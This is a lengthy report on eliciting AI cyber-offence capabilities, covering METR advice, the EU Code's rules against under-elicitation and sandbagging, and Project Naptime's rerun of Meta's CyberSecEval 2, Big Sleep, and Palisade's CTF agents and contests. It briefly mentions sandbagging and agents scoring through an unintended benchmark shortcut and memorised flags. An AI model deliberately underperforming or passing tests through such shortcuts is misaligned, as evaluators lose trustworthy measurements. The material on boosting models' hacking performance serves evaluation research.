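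Overfitting can also hide a capability. A setup tuned too closely to the development tasks may do worse on new tasks than a simpler one would. If the development score is much higher than the test score, METR suggests also testing an agent that fits the development set less closely.

The harm from overfitting a prompt depends on what evaluators want to claim. If a prompt written for one capture-the-flag challenge leads the model to the flag without giving away the solution, the model can solve that challenge. But overfitting inflates the estimate of how often it would solve others.

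Models may also have seen task solutions in training. METR advises excluding a task only when there is specific evidence of this, such as long verbatim quotations from a published solution. A surprisingly high score is not enough, because evaluators who excluded tasks on that basis could discard the results that should worry them.

### What the EU Code requires

European rules give elicitation some legal weight. The EU's AI Act places special obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models on the market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one voluntary way to meet them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, providers that don't sign the code can show compliance by other means, and the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.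 The experts who chaired the drafting say in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these obligations.

Signatories promise to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and sandbagging. The techniques must at least match what the relevant misuse actors could do. They must also match the way people are likely to use the model, including the scaffolds and tools of products the provider plans to build with it.

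The European Commission's Code is unusually specific about resources. Evaluation teams need enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores. They also need access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators with adequate access and resources, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or an early search finds nobody suitable.

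The Code defines the attacker less clearly. It describes outsiders who try to break into the developer's own organisation as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million, but it sets no such figures for people who misuse the model. Signatories identify those actors from their own risk scenarios, so a provider that assumes weak attackers has less searching to do.

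Practice varied widely in the Code's first months. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation with the Code's requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each reported several techniques. Google DeepMind, for example, gave its model 10 to 50 attempts at cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI gave GPT-5 12 attempts at CTFs. OpenAI also used helpful-only versions and custom training, but did not specify which tests used them. The institute found no mention of such techniques for the models it checked from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Those companies may have done unreported work, and the comparison predates the Commission's enforcement powers by at least eight months. Still, readers of their published results could not tell whether a model failed a task because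 it lacked the capability or because testers had not tried hard enough to elicit it.

### When to stop

METR's stopping rule is the easiest to check, because a reviewer can see whether the evaluators addressed the five main causes of failure. But the number five is arbitrary, and the sixth cause might hide a dangerous ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators how to search and what to record, but its section on elicitation has no rule for when to stop. It advises them to weigh thoroughness against cost, and acknowledges that it is an open question what a poorly funded evaluator should do first.

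The European Commission's Code ties the required effort to the state of the art, which it defines as the forefront of research, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. This standard rises as methods improve, but it depends on what other evaluators know how to do, and they may all have missed the same thing. A provider could therefore comply fully and still underestimate what attackers will elicit from the model once someone invents a better scaffold.

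Twenty business days is a limit on resources, like the fixed hours of a penetration test. It prevents a perfunctory effort, but the score may still have been rising when the time ran out.

### The same setup, or the best one for each model

Many evaluators want to compare models as well as bound their capabilities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science holds that evaluators should always score every model the same way. They should also keep prompts and other settings the same if they want to compare how models respond to a particular prompt. To learn what each model can do, they may need a different prompt for each, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about its capabilities.

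Using the same setup for every model can favour one over another, so the measured gap between two models can depend heavily on which setup the evaluators choose. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes a blinded test of three frontier models under four setups, ranging from a plain chatbot to a prompt that told the model to help users verify its answers. That prompt raised one model's score for supporting verification to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. The test measured helpful behaviour rather than hacking ability, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

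When evaluators choose the best setup for each model, the scores partly measure how much effort they put into each one. A developer that spends a month on its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's will probably find that its own scores higher. Evaluators can reduce this bias by giving each model the same tuning tasks, number of revisions and staff time, then using whichever setup works best for that model. Some bias will remain if the staff are more familiar with one model than another.

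A fixed setup is often worth the loss in measured performance when the goal is to track progress, which is why AISI keeps its simple scaffold and token cap. NIST (2026) has gone further with a new programme that tests models volunteered by developers on hidden data, using common metrics and scoring. Hiding the data prevents developers from training on the test tasks, but also from studying their model's failures on them and improving the setup.

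Evaluators with enough money can publish two scores for each model, one from the common setup and one from the best setup they found. The first is better for ranking models and following trends, while the second, together with the record of everything else they tried, is the one to use for bounding what an attacker could do.

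## CyberSecEval 2 and Project Naptime: adding tools and room to reason

In 2024, two teams tested GPT-4 Turbo on the same hacking exercises and got very different scores. Meta ran the tests in the spring and concluded that language models were not yet much use for attacking software. In June, Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used programs, reran two groups of the exercises with a different setup. The rise in GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.05 to 1.00 comes from this rerun. The models are now outdated, but the published scores are detailed enough to distinguish several causes of the improvement.

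### Meta's test

CyberSecEval 2 (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) is a suite of benchmarks for the security risks of language models. One part tests whether a model can exploit a flaw in a program of about 100 lines. Software generated most of the programs at random, so that models could not have memorised the answers. It also produced a working solution to each, which guaranteed that the task was possible.

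Project Zero later reran the two groups of tests that involve memory errors in C and C++ programs. In the buffer overflow tests, the program copies its input into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the length, so an input that is too long overwrites a neighbouring value. The model gets half marks for changing that value and full marks for setting it to a number in the required range. The advanced memory corruption tests cover more kinds of error and are graded pass or fail.

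The model received the whole source file and had to reply with one input that would trigger the flaw. It could not write out any reasoning or run the program. It had to get exact lengths and binary values right without a calculator, and it received no feedback on how close its answer was. Bhatt and colleagues queried each of the models several times but averaged the scores, which made the results more precise without giving them more chances to succeed.

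None of the models did well. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that the models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states", though they expected scores to rise as models got better at coding. They had designed the benchmark to work with any kind of system, so anyone could have attached tools to a model and run the same exercises. But they tested the models without tools and still stated their conclusion about the models in general.

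### What Project Zero changed

Glazunov and Brand thought that Meta had posed the tasks in an unrealistically difficult way, because human researchers find flaws by forming a hypothesis, testing it and revising it many times. Since mid-2023 they had been developing an agent called Naptime, named for the naps they hoped to take while it worked. They based it on five principles:

- The model has space to reason. Models gave more accurate answers when they explained themselves at length.
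- The environment is interactive, so the model can see why an input failed and correct a near miss.
- The model has specialised tools like those a human researcher uses, but simple enough not to overwhelm it.
- Verification is perfect, in the sense that a program checks every solution and nobody has to judge a plausible but vague explanation.
- The model makes several independent attempts. Glazunov and Brand had hoped it would explore several hypotheses within one attempt, but this turned out to be very inefficient.

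Naptime gives the model four tools. A code browser looks up parts of the program, which is unnecessary for a 100-line program but necessary for a large codebase. A Python interpreter does exact arithmetic and builds inputs that are hard to write by hand. A debugger runs the program on a chosen input, pauses it and shows what is in memory. A reporting tool lets the model give up or declare success, which triggers the automatic check.

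In one published run, GPT-4 read the program function by function, spotted the unsafe copy and used Python to build an input. The program rejected it because the model had left out a number the program expected first. The debugger's output showed the mistake, and the model's second input crashed the program. Under Meta's rules, the attempt would have ended with the first input.

Glazunov and Brand introduced the reasoning, the feedback and the tools together, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed. Either room to reason or a debugger might have produced much of the gain without the other. They did report separate figures for repeated attempts and for a change in how they detected crashes.

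### GPT-4 Turbo's scores

Glazunov and Brand first repeated Meta's test with Meta's own prompt to check that they could reproduce the original results. They then measured both this setup and Naptime over 1, 10 and 20 attempts (pass@k). The last column of the table gives scores after they removed an unintended easy solution from the memory corruption tests.

| Setup for GPT-4 Turbo | Attempts | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, corrected |
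|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's published score | 1 | 0.05 | 0.16 | – |
| Meta's prompt, rerun | 1 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Meta's prompt, rerun | 10 | 0.12 | – | – |
| Meta's prompt, rerun | 20 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Meta's prompt, better crash detection | 1 | – | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, better crash detection | 10 | – | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Meta's prompt, better crash detection | 20 | – | 0.42 | 0.32 |
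| Naptime | 1 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime | 10 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Naptime | 20 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

On the buffer overflow tests, repeated attempts with Meta's prompt raised the score from 0.02 to 0.20, but every success earned only half marks. The model therefore got halfway on about 40% of the tasks and completely solved none. It could earn half marks by finding an input whose length fell within a four-byte range. Glazunov and Brand noticed that the GPT models' answers varied more than those of Google's Gemini models, so the GPT models hit that range by luck more often. The researchers expected the score to level off around 0.50 however many times they repeated the test.

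With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 in a single attempt and 1.00 over ten. Half marks on every task would give 0.50, so the model must have completely solved at least 42% of the tasks in the single attempt. An attempt with Naptime is much longer than one with Meta's prompt, since it can have up to 16 steps and the model can run the program along the way. But twenty attempts with Meta's prompt also call the model twenty times, and they produced no complete solutions. Feedback, tools or room to reason evidently helped the model more than extra guesses did.

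### Four causes of one rise

On the memory corruption tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in Meta's paper and 0.76 over 20 attempts with Naptime. This increase is harder to interpret because it has at least four causes.

Better crash detection accounts for 0.16 of the increase. A program that has corrupted its own memory may keep running, so a correct answer can look like a failure. Glazunov and Brand added AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't. This doubled the score for a single attempt with Meta's prompt, from 0.16 to 0.32. The old scoring had missed about half of the model's successes, which METR would count as spurious failures, so the higher score doesn't mean the model got better at the task.

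The other 0.44 comes from the repeated attempts and from Naptime's tools, feedback and room to reason. The share we attribute to each change depends on which we make first. With Meta's prompt, going from 1 attempt to 20 adds 0.10, and switching to Naptime then adds 0.34. If we switch to Naptime first, it adds only 0.04 on a single attempt, and going to 20 attempts then adds 0.40. The two changes work much better together than apart, probably because a model that can test its ideas gains more from starting again with a different idea.

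The fourth cause was a flaw in the benchmark. Many of the generated programs contained a helper function that stopped the program if it met a character it didn't recognise. The model could often trigger this check directly, and the crash counted as a success even though the model had not found the memory error. Verification reliably detected crashes but did not check whether the memory error had caused them. Tests from 2026 have produced more elaborate false successes.

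When Glazunov and Brand removed the check and reran the tests, Naptime's score over 20 attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55, and the score with Meta's prompt fell from 0.42 to 0.32. The flaw had exaggerated Naptime's lead, which shrank from 0.34 to 0.23 on the corrected tests. That is still a large effect, and I would use the corrected figures for any estimate of what Naptime added.

The correction also changed which model ranked first. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell only from 0.60 to 0.58, which left it slightly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo. The gap is too small to mean much, but the change in ranking shows that a shortcut can distort comparisons between models as well as between setups.

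Glazunov and Brand discovered the flaw by reviewing their results, and they published both sets of scores. But the summary at the top of their article gives the uncorrected result, as an improvement from 0.24 to 0.76. The 0.24 must belong to another model in Meta's paper, presumably the one with the best score, because the two models they reran from that paper, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, had scored 0.16 and 0.14. Comparing the best result in each study is a reasonable way to report a new record, but it does not measure the effect of elicitation on any one model. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose nearly fivefold on the original tests and by about the same factor on the corrected ones, compared with about threefold in the summary.

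### One missing sentence

At first, Naptime raised the scores of weaker models much less. Over 20 attempts at the buffer overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Pro, rose from 0.01 to 0.26.

Part of the explanation was that Meta's prompt did not tell the model it had to exploit a memory error to get the top score. Glazunov and Brand had left this out of Naptime's prompt as well, and when they read the transcripts, they saw that the omission was holding the smaller models back. They added one sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it to get the top score, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

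The sentence described the kind of task but not where the flaw was or how to exploit it. A real attacker would know what kind of task it was and would tell the model. So the 0.26 had mostly measured whether Flash could guess what the evaluators wanted. Specialists had designed the setup that produced this score, with a debugger, Python, 16 steps and 20 attempts, yet no one could have told from the score alone that the instructions were at fault. Glazunov and Brand expected a similar improvement for GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not report testing it.

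Smaller models also had trouble operating the tools. A model has to request the right code, write valid Python, run the program and report the result, and a mistake at any stage can make the attempt fail. On the corrected memory corruption tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored slightly worse in a single attempt with Naptime (0.19) than with Meta's prompt and better crash detection (0.22). Glazunov and Brand thought a simpler environment would probably help such models, though it would remove flexibility that larger models could use.

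Even Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with Naptime when it had a single attempt at these tests, scoring 0.22 with it and 0.27 without. Over 20 attempts it did better with Naptime, scoring 0.58 compared with 0.32. Evaluators who tried each setup only once to save money would have chosen the one that gets lower scores from this model over 20 attempts.

### A plateau that was not a limit

With Meta's prompt and better crash detection, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 on the corrected tests after both 10 and 20 attempts. With Naptime, the same model solved more than half of the tasks, although the earlier results alone would have suggested that it could solve only about a third.

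Naptime's scores were not an upper limit either. Glazunov and Brand did not search extensively for the best settings, and scores rose in two further experiments with the Gemini models. Doubling the number of attempts to 40 raised Flash's score from 0.53 to 0.67 and Pro's from 0.60 to 0.68. Allowing 32 steps instead of 16, with 20 attempts, raised Pro's score from 0.60 to 0.76. Both experiments used the uncorrected tests, so some of the gains may come from the models finding the unintended solution more often.

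The resources were within easy reach of an attacker. Debuggers and Python are free, and someone with their own copy of the program can easily make twenty attempts. The expertise was less common, since Naptime's designers were professional vulnerability researchers who had worked on it for about a year. Meta's scores therefore fell well short of what a skilled attacker could have got from GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, but they may have been closer to what a beginner could have got.

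### Was Meta's conclusion wrong?

Project Zero overturned Meta's scores but largely agreed about their practical significance. Glazunov and Brand wrote that models had to improve substantially before they could make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work. Every exercise contained a flaw, and the model always reached it by supplying an input. In a large system, much of the work is deciding where to look and understanding what an attacker could control. Glazunov and Brand compared solving the exercises to using a specialised fuzzer as one step in a manual review.

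Meta may well have been right that the models of early 2024 would not disrupt cybersecurity, but the low scores it reported were poor evidence for this, because the same models could score several times higher on the same tests. The better argument for its conclusion was that even a perfect score would not have shown that a model could attack real software.

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (July 2024), the next version of Meta's benchmark, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues again tested models without tools or worked examples, and found that Meta's new Llama 3 405B outscored GPT-4 Turbo by 22%. They acknowledged that Naptime had improved results with tools and an agent, listed the lack of tools and agent designs in their own tests as a limitation, and planned to explore them in future.

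Wan and colleagues also tested Llama 3 models as autonomous hacking agents in a simulated ransomware attack. The models did not exploit a vulnerability in any of the 85 runs. The team judged the risk of successful autonomous attacks to be low because the models had shown such limited capabilities. But it noted that it had not tried advanced prompting, and that more work on prompts, fine-tuning or an agent framework might improve the results. Attackers could try all of these methods because Meta was releasing the weights.

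### Big Sleep and later models

Within months, Naptime became Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind. In autumn 2024, Google Project Zero (2024) announced that the agent had found an exploitable memory error in real software, the widely used database engine SQLite. The developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 0.02 on the buffer overflow exercises over 20 attempts with Meta's prompt. An evaluator who relied on that score to judge the model's ability would not have expected the discovery.

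The team had made the search easier by giving the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asking it to look for related problems. This reduced the need to work out where to look, which Glazunov and Brand had identified as a large part of real research. The flaw was still not trivial to find, as the team failed to rediscover it with a general-purpose fuzzer after 150 hours of processor time. But Google Project Zero cautioned that a fuzzer designed for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

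In July 2025, Big Sleep found another SQLite vulnerability that only threat actors knew about, and Google blocked it before they could exploit it, according to *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025). The agent had help from Google's threat intelligence. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google refused to explain how it had blocked the exploitation, so outsiders can't tell how much the model contributed and how much the threat intelligence did.

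By 2026 the comparison with fuzzers had changed. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, on the engine in Google's Chrome browser. From April to September, Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities that developers later fixed, and Fuzzilli found 37. Fuzzilli had been ahead by 178 to 95 before Groß removed duplicates and reports that led to no fix. Only 25% of the vulnerabilities overlapped, although the overlap was about 60% in separate experiments. On either estimate, each tool missed many vulnerabilities that the other could find.

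Google has also built a newer agent around its Gemini models to search the rest of Chrome. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes one flaw the agent found that had been in the code for more than 13 years and could have let an attacker who had already compromised part of the browser read files on the user's computer. In October, Cubbins's *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company XBOW had used an OpenAI model to build a complete attack on Chrome in six days.

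These later results reflect better models as well as better setups, so they can't be used to measure how far Meta under-elicited GPT-4 Turbo. But they mean Meta's conclusion about models "in their present states" is out of date. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit vulnerabilities. In November, Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026) reported that criminals and state-backed groups were using multi-agent AI frameworks to speed up intrusions.

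## InterCode-CTF and the 2025 hacking competitions: simpler agents and more teams

In late 2024, a small team at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, achieved an improvement comparable to Project Naptime's using well-known prompting methods, a few software packages and repeated attempts. In March 2025, Palisade left much of the search for better elicitation methods to other people by inviting them to enter their own agents in two public hacking competitions.

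Palisade's first experiment used InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school-level capture-the-flag contests. The models Palisade tested are now outdated. In December 2026, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two of OpenAI's current models had beaten the hardest cyber range AISI has built.

### Four scores on one benchmark

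In 2023 the benchmark's creators reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks. Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 when Google DeepMind tested it in early 2024. In September 2024 an agent called EnIGMA solved 72 of 100, which its designers attributed to tools that let the model operate interactive programs. In December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported that Palisade's agent solved 81 of 85 without any interactive tools.

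As percentages, these results are 40, 30, 72 and 95. The tests did not all use the same model, so the rise from 30% to 95% can't be attributed to better elicitation alone. DeepMind tested a different company's model, and Palisade's best agent combined two OpenAI models that did not exist in 2023.

The task sets differ as well. Palisade left out 15 tasks: twelve needed internet resources that were no longer available, two needed the model to see images, and one had a flag that no longer matched the website it came from. DeepMind left out more. Turtayev and colleagues list seven further exclusions, but that would leave 78 tasks, not 81. Palisade also reran GPT-4 with the original method, and it again solved 40 tasks. Excluding the 15 tasks therefore raised its score from 40% to 47%.

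EnIGMA solved between 57 and 72 of the 85 tasks that Palisade kept, depending on how many of the 72 tasks it solved overall were among the 15 that Palisade excluded. Its score on Palisade's task set is therefore between 67% and 85%, which puts Palisade ahead by 9 to 24 tasks. Comparing 95% with 72% could overstate that lead by a factor of about two.

### GPT-4o under two scaffolds

Palisade's results for GPT-4o are better evidence about elicitation, because the model and the tasks stay the same. In the original scaffold, the model sees the task and its last five commands, with the output of each cut off at 500 characters. It can take at most ten actions.

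Palisade's researchers read the logs of failed runs and found several problems that METR would call spurious failures. Agents sometimes found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. They also tried to use programs that weren't installed and produced badly formatted commands. The team gave the model its full history, raised the limit on each output to 3,500 characters, installed the missing programs, and switched on a feature that forces the model's replies into a fixed format.

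The team then tried several ways of organising the agent's work. The most successful, ReAct, has the model write a thought before each command. The final agent added a single planning step partway through and had 30 turns and five attempts.

| Setup | Attempts | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original scaffold | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4o, original scaffold | 10 | 43 |
| GPT-4o, ReAct without a plan | 5 | 78 |
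| GPT-4o, ReAct with its own plan | 5 | 79 |
| GPT-4o, ReAct with a plan from o1-preview | 5 | 81 |

With GPT-4o alone, the number of solved tasks tripled, from 26 to 79. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that the work took five weeks. Some of the gain came from repeated attempts, since the original scaffold solved 43 tasks when given ten attempts. The new agent had only half as many attempts, so the other 36 tasks must come from its new design or its longer attempts.

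Petrov and Volkov compare GPT-4o's later result with a score of "up to 40%" that they attribute to GPT-4o in the original benchmark paper, but that score belongs to GPT-4. GPT-4o started at about 31%, so it improved by more than they say.

With the original scaffold and one attempt, GPT-4o solved 14 fewer tasks than the older GPT-4. The gap may mostly reflect how well each model worked within the scaffold's restrictions, but anyone tracking progress with that fixed setup would have concluded that OpenAI's models were getting worse at hacking.

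OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o produced much lower scores than Palisade's. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model solved 19% of high-school-level CTF tasks, even with hacking tools, ten attempts and up to 30 rounds of tool use in each attempt. OpenAI used its own set of tasks, which may have been harder, so we can't attribute the difference to elicitation alone. But one failure OpenAI describes looks avoidable. The model sometimes printed large files that filled its context window, which Palisade's cap on output length prevents.

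Palisade's figure probably overestimates performance on new tasks of the same kind, because the team improved its agent on the same tasks it used for the final score. The figure is still fine as a lower bound on what the model can do on those 85 tasks, apart from any flags the model had memorised.

### What the ablation can and can't tell us

Turtayev and colleagues ran an ablation study to find out which parts of the final setup mattered, changing one part at a time.

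| Change to the best setup | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan in place of o1-preview | 79 |
| No plan | 78 |
| No extra software packages | 78 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds, not 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns, not 30 | 77 |
| No enforced reply format | 73 |
| Smaller model (GPT-4o-mini) for everything but the plan | 71 |

With any one component of the scaffold removed or weakened, the agent solved 73 to 79 tasks, or 86% to 93%. Most of these differences are only two to four tasks and could easily be due to chance. The effect of the enforced format is the most likely to be real, because a model that garbles its commands can fail on any task, whatever it knows about hacking.

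An evaluator who forgot one of these components would have underestimated the agent by at most eight tasks. But the losses in the table don't add up to the whole improvement. The separate losses from dropping the plan, the packages, the long timeout, the extra turns and the format total 21 tasks, which would leave 60 solved, whereas GPT-4o with the original scaffold solved 43 in ten attempts and 26 in one.

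There are two likely reasons. The components may partly substitute for one another, so the agent can cope with losing any one of them but not all of them. For example, an agent with no plan can still recover from a bad start if it has 30 turns. The ablation also left out some of the most promising candidates. Turtayev and colleagues call ReAct their most significant improvement, but the table has no row in which the agent stops writing down its thoughts, gets only one attempt, or uses the old five-command memory.

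The row for 10 turns is also hard to interpret. The planning step normally came just before turn 12, so unless the team moved it, this agent never received a plan either. It still solved 77 tasks with at most 50 turns over its five attempts, whereas the original scaffold solved 43 with up to 100, so the number of turns was evidently not what had limited GPT-4o.

The team also tried a more elaborate method called Tree of Thoughts, in which the agent tries five candidate actions at each step and continues from the most promising ones. It did no better than the simpler agent, but only four tasks were still unsolved, so there was almost no room to improve.

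On these tasks, the serious mistake was to keep a scaffold that had several ordinary faults at once, which an evaluator could find by reading the logs. Evaluators did not need the cleverest scaffold, or every component of a good one. *InterCode* (2023) had already described an agent that failed a task until the prompt mentioned a useful software package. The agent then installed the package and found the flag.

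Missing parts may matter more on harder tasks. A model without a particular package can often write a few lines of code that do the same job, but at Cyber Apocalypse, Palisade's agents lacked something they could not replace.

### Flags from memory

The picoCTF tasks had been public for years, and people post solutions online. Turtayev and colleagues became suspicious of their own score because it was far above earlier ones and because an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes got stuck and submitted flags from unrelated tasks.

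The researchers tested for memorisation by asking the agent to submit flags without working on the tasks. It got 9 right. Seven of those took only one or two turns, and the researchers concluded that these tasks were probably easy. But a model that had memorised the flags would also be expected to answer quickly, so the number of turns doesn't show which explanation is right.

Nine tasks are too few to explain the result. If the full agent solved all nine, removing them leaves a score of 72 out of 76, which is still 95%. The check catches flags that the model can recite, but it would miss a model that remembers how someone solved the task and follows the same steps. In one case the agent used a website address that belonged to a different task, and retrieved that task's flag. The researchers concluded that OpenAI's training data probably included part of the benchmark, which might also explain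 why GPT models started out ahead of Gemini.

Contamination can't easily explain the rise from 26 to 79, since GPT-4o had the same training data throughout. A better scaffold might have made memorised solutions easier to use, but some of the improvement would have to have another cause. Contamination does make picoCTF results weaker evidence of how a model would perform on systems that nobody has written about. Live competitions test that better, because the organisers usually write new tasks.

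### AI vs. Humans

Palisade ran AI vs. Humans with Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, on 14–16 March 2025. The 20 tasks covered cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Palisade used only tasks that agents could work on entirely on their own machine, to make it easy for AI teams to take part. After trying its InterCode agent on older tasks of this kind, it aimed for a difficulty at which AI would solve about half.

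Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one task. Petrov and Volkov list seven AI agents, two of them Palisade's own. A week later, two of the AI teams entered four agents in Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger and more varied Hack The Box contest.

| Agent | AI vs. Humans: solved (of 20) | Rank | Cyber Apocalypse: solved (of 62) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 | 20 | 859 |
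| Palisade, Claude Code | 19 | 21 | 5 | 2,496 |
| FCT | 19 | 30 | – | – |
| Imperturbable | 19 | 33 | – | – |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 | – | – |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 | – | – |
| Palisade, ReAct with plan | 14 | 66 | 2 | 3,199 |
| Palisade, Aider | – | – | 3 | 2,953 |

Palisade had set the difficulty using its own agent, and that agent came last among the AI entries. It solved 14 tasks, more than the 10 or so the organisers had expected, but four other agents solved 19 each. If Palisade had relied on its own scaffold, which had recently produced the best published score on InterCode-CTF, it would have missed at least five tasks that AI agents could already do.

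The number of tasks an entry solved had little to do with how much work went into it. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their agent. Imperturbable's developer spent 17, mainly on adapting EnIGMA and Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and on prompts that discouraged the model from guessing flags. Palisade's second entry was unmodified Claude Code with instructions for CTFs. All three solved 19 of the 20 tasks. The extra work may have made CAI faster, since it finished 13 places above Imperturbable, but with only one task left unsolved, the contest couldn't show whether it also made CAI more capable.

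The choice of model probably mattered too. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) say in *CAI* that they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic also entered Claude in the contest, and Claude's score and rank match those of the entry listed as FCT. If FCT was Anthropic's entry, all four agents that solved 19 tasks used Claude, whereas Palisade had built its ReAct agent around OpenAI's models.

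The published counts of AI teams disagree. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that five of eight AI teams solved 19 tasks, while Petrov and Volkov of Palisade report four of seven. Anthropic ranks its entry, FCT, fourth of eight, but Palisade's list ranks it third. These figures would be consistent if Palisade's list omits one agent that solved 19 tasks and ranked above FCT.

No agent solved the twentieth task, though about 14% of the active human teams did. Hack The Box guessed that it required inspecting a running program's memory or untangling deliberately scrambled code. If most of the best agents used the same model, they may have failed for the same reason, which would make the eight AI teams' failures weaker evidence that the task was beyond the models of the time. The evidence is also weaker because CAI's developers stopped their agent after three hours of a 48-hour event.

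Accidents also affected the rankings. The Anthropic researcher who was meant to start Claude was moving into a new flat and launched it 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have come 22nd overall and first among the AI teams if it had started on time. The delay lowered its rank but didn't change the number of tasks it solved.

### Why the agents did so badly at Cyber Apocalypse

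Cyber Apocalypse ran from 21 to 26 March, with 8,129 teams. The agents appeared to have reached their limit, because Palisade's Claude Code solved 5 of 62 tasks after solving 19 of 20 a week earlier.

The main reason was the scaffold, which Palisade had not designed to connect to other machines. About two-thirds of the tasks required such a connection, so roughly 40 of the 57 failures don't measure the model's skill.

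Still, that leaves about 20 tasks the agent could have solved locally, and it solved no more than 5 of them. Cyber Apocalypse covered 11 categories, compared with two in the earlier contest, and the remaining tasks may have been harder. The scaffold, which Petrov and Volkov blame for the poor performance, explains only part of the result.

CAI's result has a different problem, which is that readers could mistake two counts of the same performance for separate results. Its developers stopped it after three hours here too, when it was in 22nd place, and it fell to 859th as human teams kept working for days. They report that it captured 30 of 77 flags (39%), while Palisade reports that it solved 20 of 62 challenges (32%). Both are correct because some challenges had more than one flag, and *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) gives both counts for the same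 three hours.

CAI solved the 20 challenges in a small fraction of the time available, so 20 is a lower bound on what it could have solved. Its later record suggests that it would have solved more with more time. At a contest on industrial control systems later in 2025, an improved version had 2,900 points after two hours, 11,700 after seven and 18,900 after twenty. These figures come from a paper by Alias Robotics, the company that makes CAI, and the paper is promotional in places. Still, the pattern is plausible for any agent working through a long list of tasks.

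Petrov and Volkov used the Cyber Apocalypse data to estimate a time horizon of about an hour, meaning that AI agents had a 50% chance of solving challenges that took a median participant that long. If they counted the challenges that CAI never reached as failures, this biased the estimate downward. Hack The Box's timing probably biases it upward, because it runs from when someone first opens a challenge to when they submit the flag, which can include meals and sleep. The estimate is best treated as an order of magnitude.

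### Paying other people to search

Petrov and Volkov propose elicitation bounties, in which an organiser offers prizes for the best AI performance anyone can get on a set of tasks. Each new team tries more setups, and independent teams are less likely to share one group's blind spots, as Palisade found when outsiders beat its own agent.

The prize pool for AI vs. Humans was only $7,500, and CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, advertised it to human participants as well, so the AI teams may have received only part of it. CAI won $750, or $1.50 an hour for 500 hours of development, although its developers were also building a tool with other uses. The entrants therefore did the search largely at their own expense. A government that wanted this work done regularly could not assume that entrants would always do this, particularly once the tasks became hard enough to need months of effort.

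The turnout is a bigger worry. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build AI for offensive security, and none accepted. One of the three invited research groups and one of the two invited frontier AI companies took part. The other entrants, including CAI, signed up on their own. Petrov and Volkov suspect that the start-ups did not need publicity because they already had customers or a good record in programmes that pay for reported software flaws.

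So the people with the most experience in getting models to hack were largely absent. Commercial firms have reasons to keep their best methods private, and criminals and intelligence agencies have even stronger reasons. A public contest can represent hobbyists and researchers fairly well, but a poor result there is weak evidence about what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

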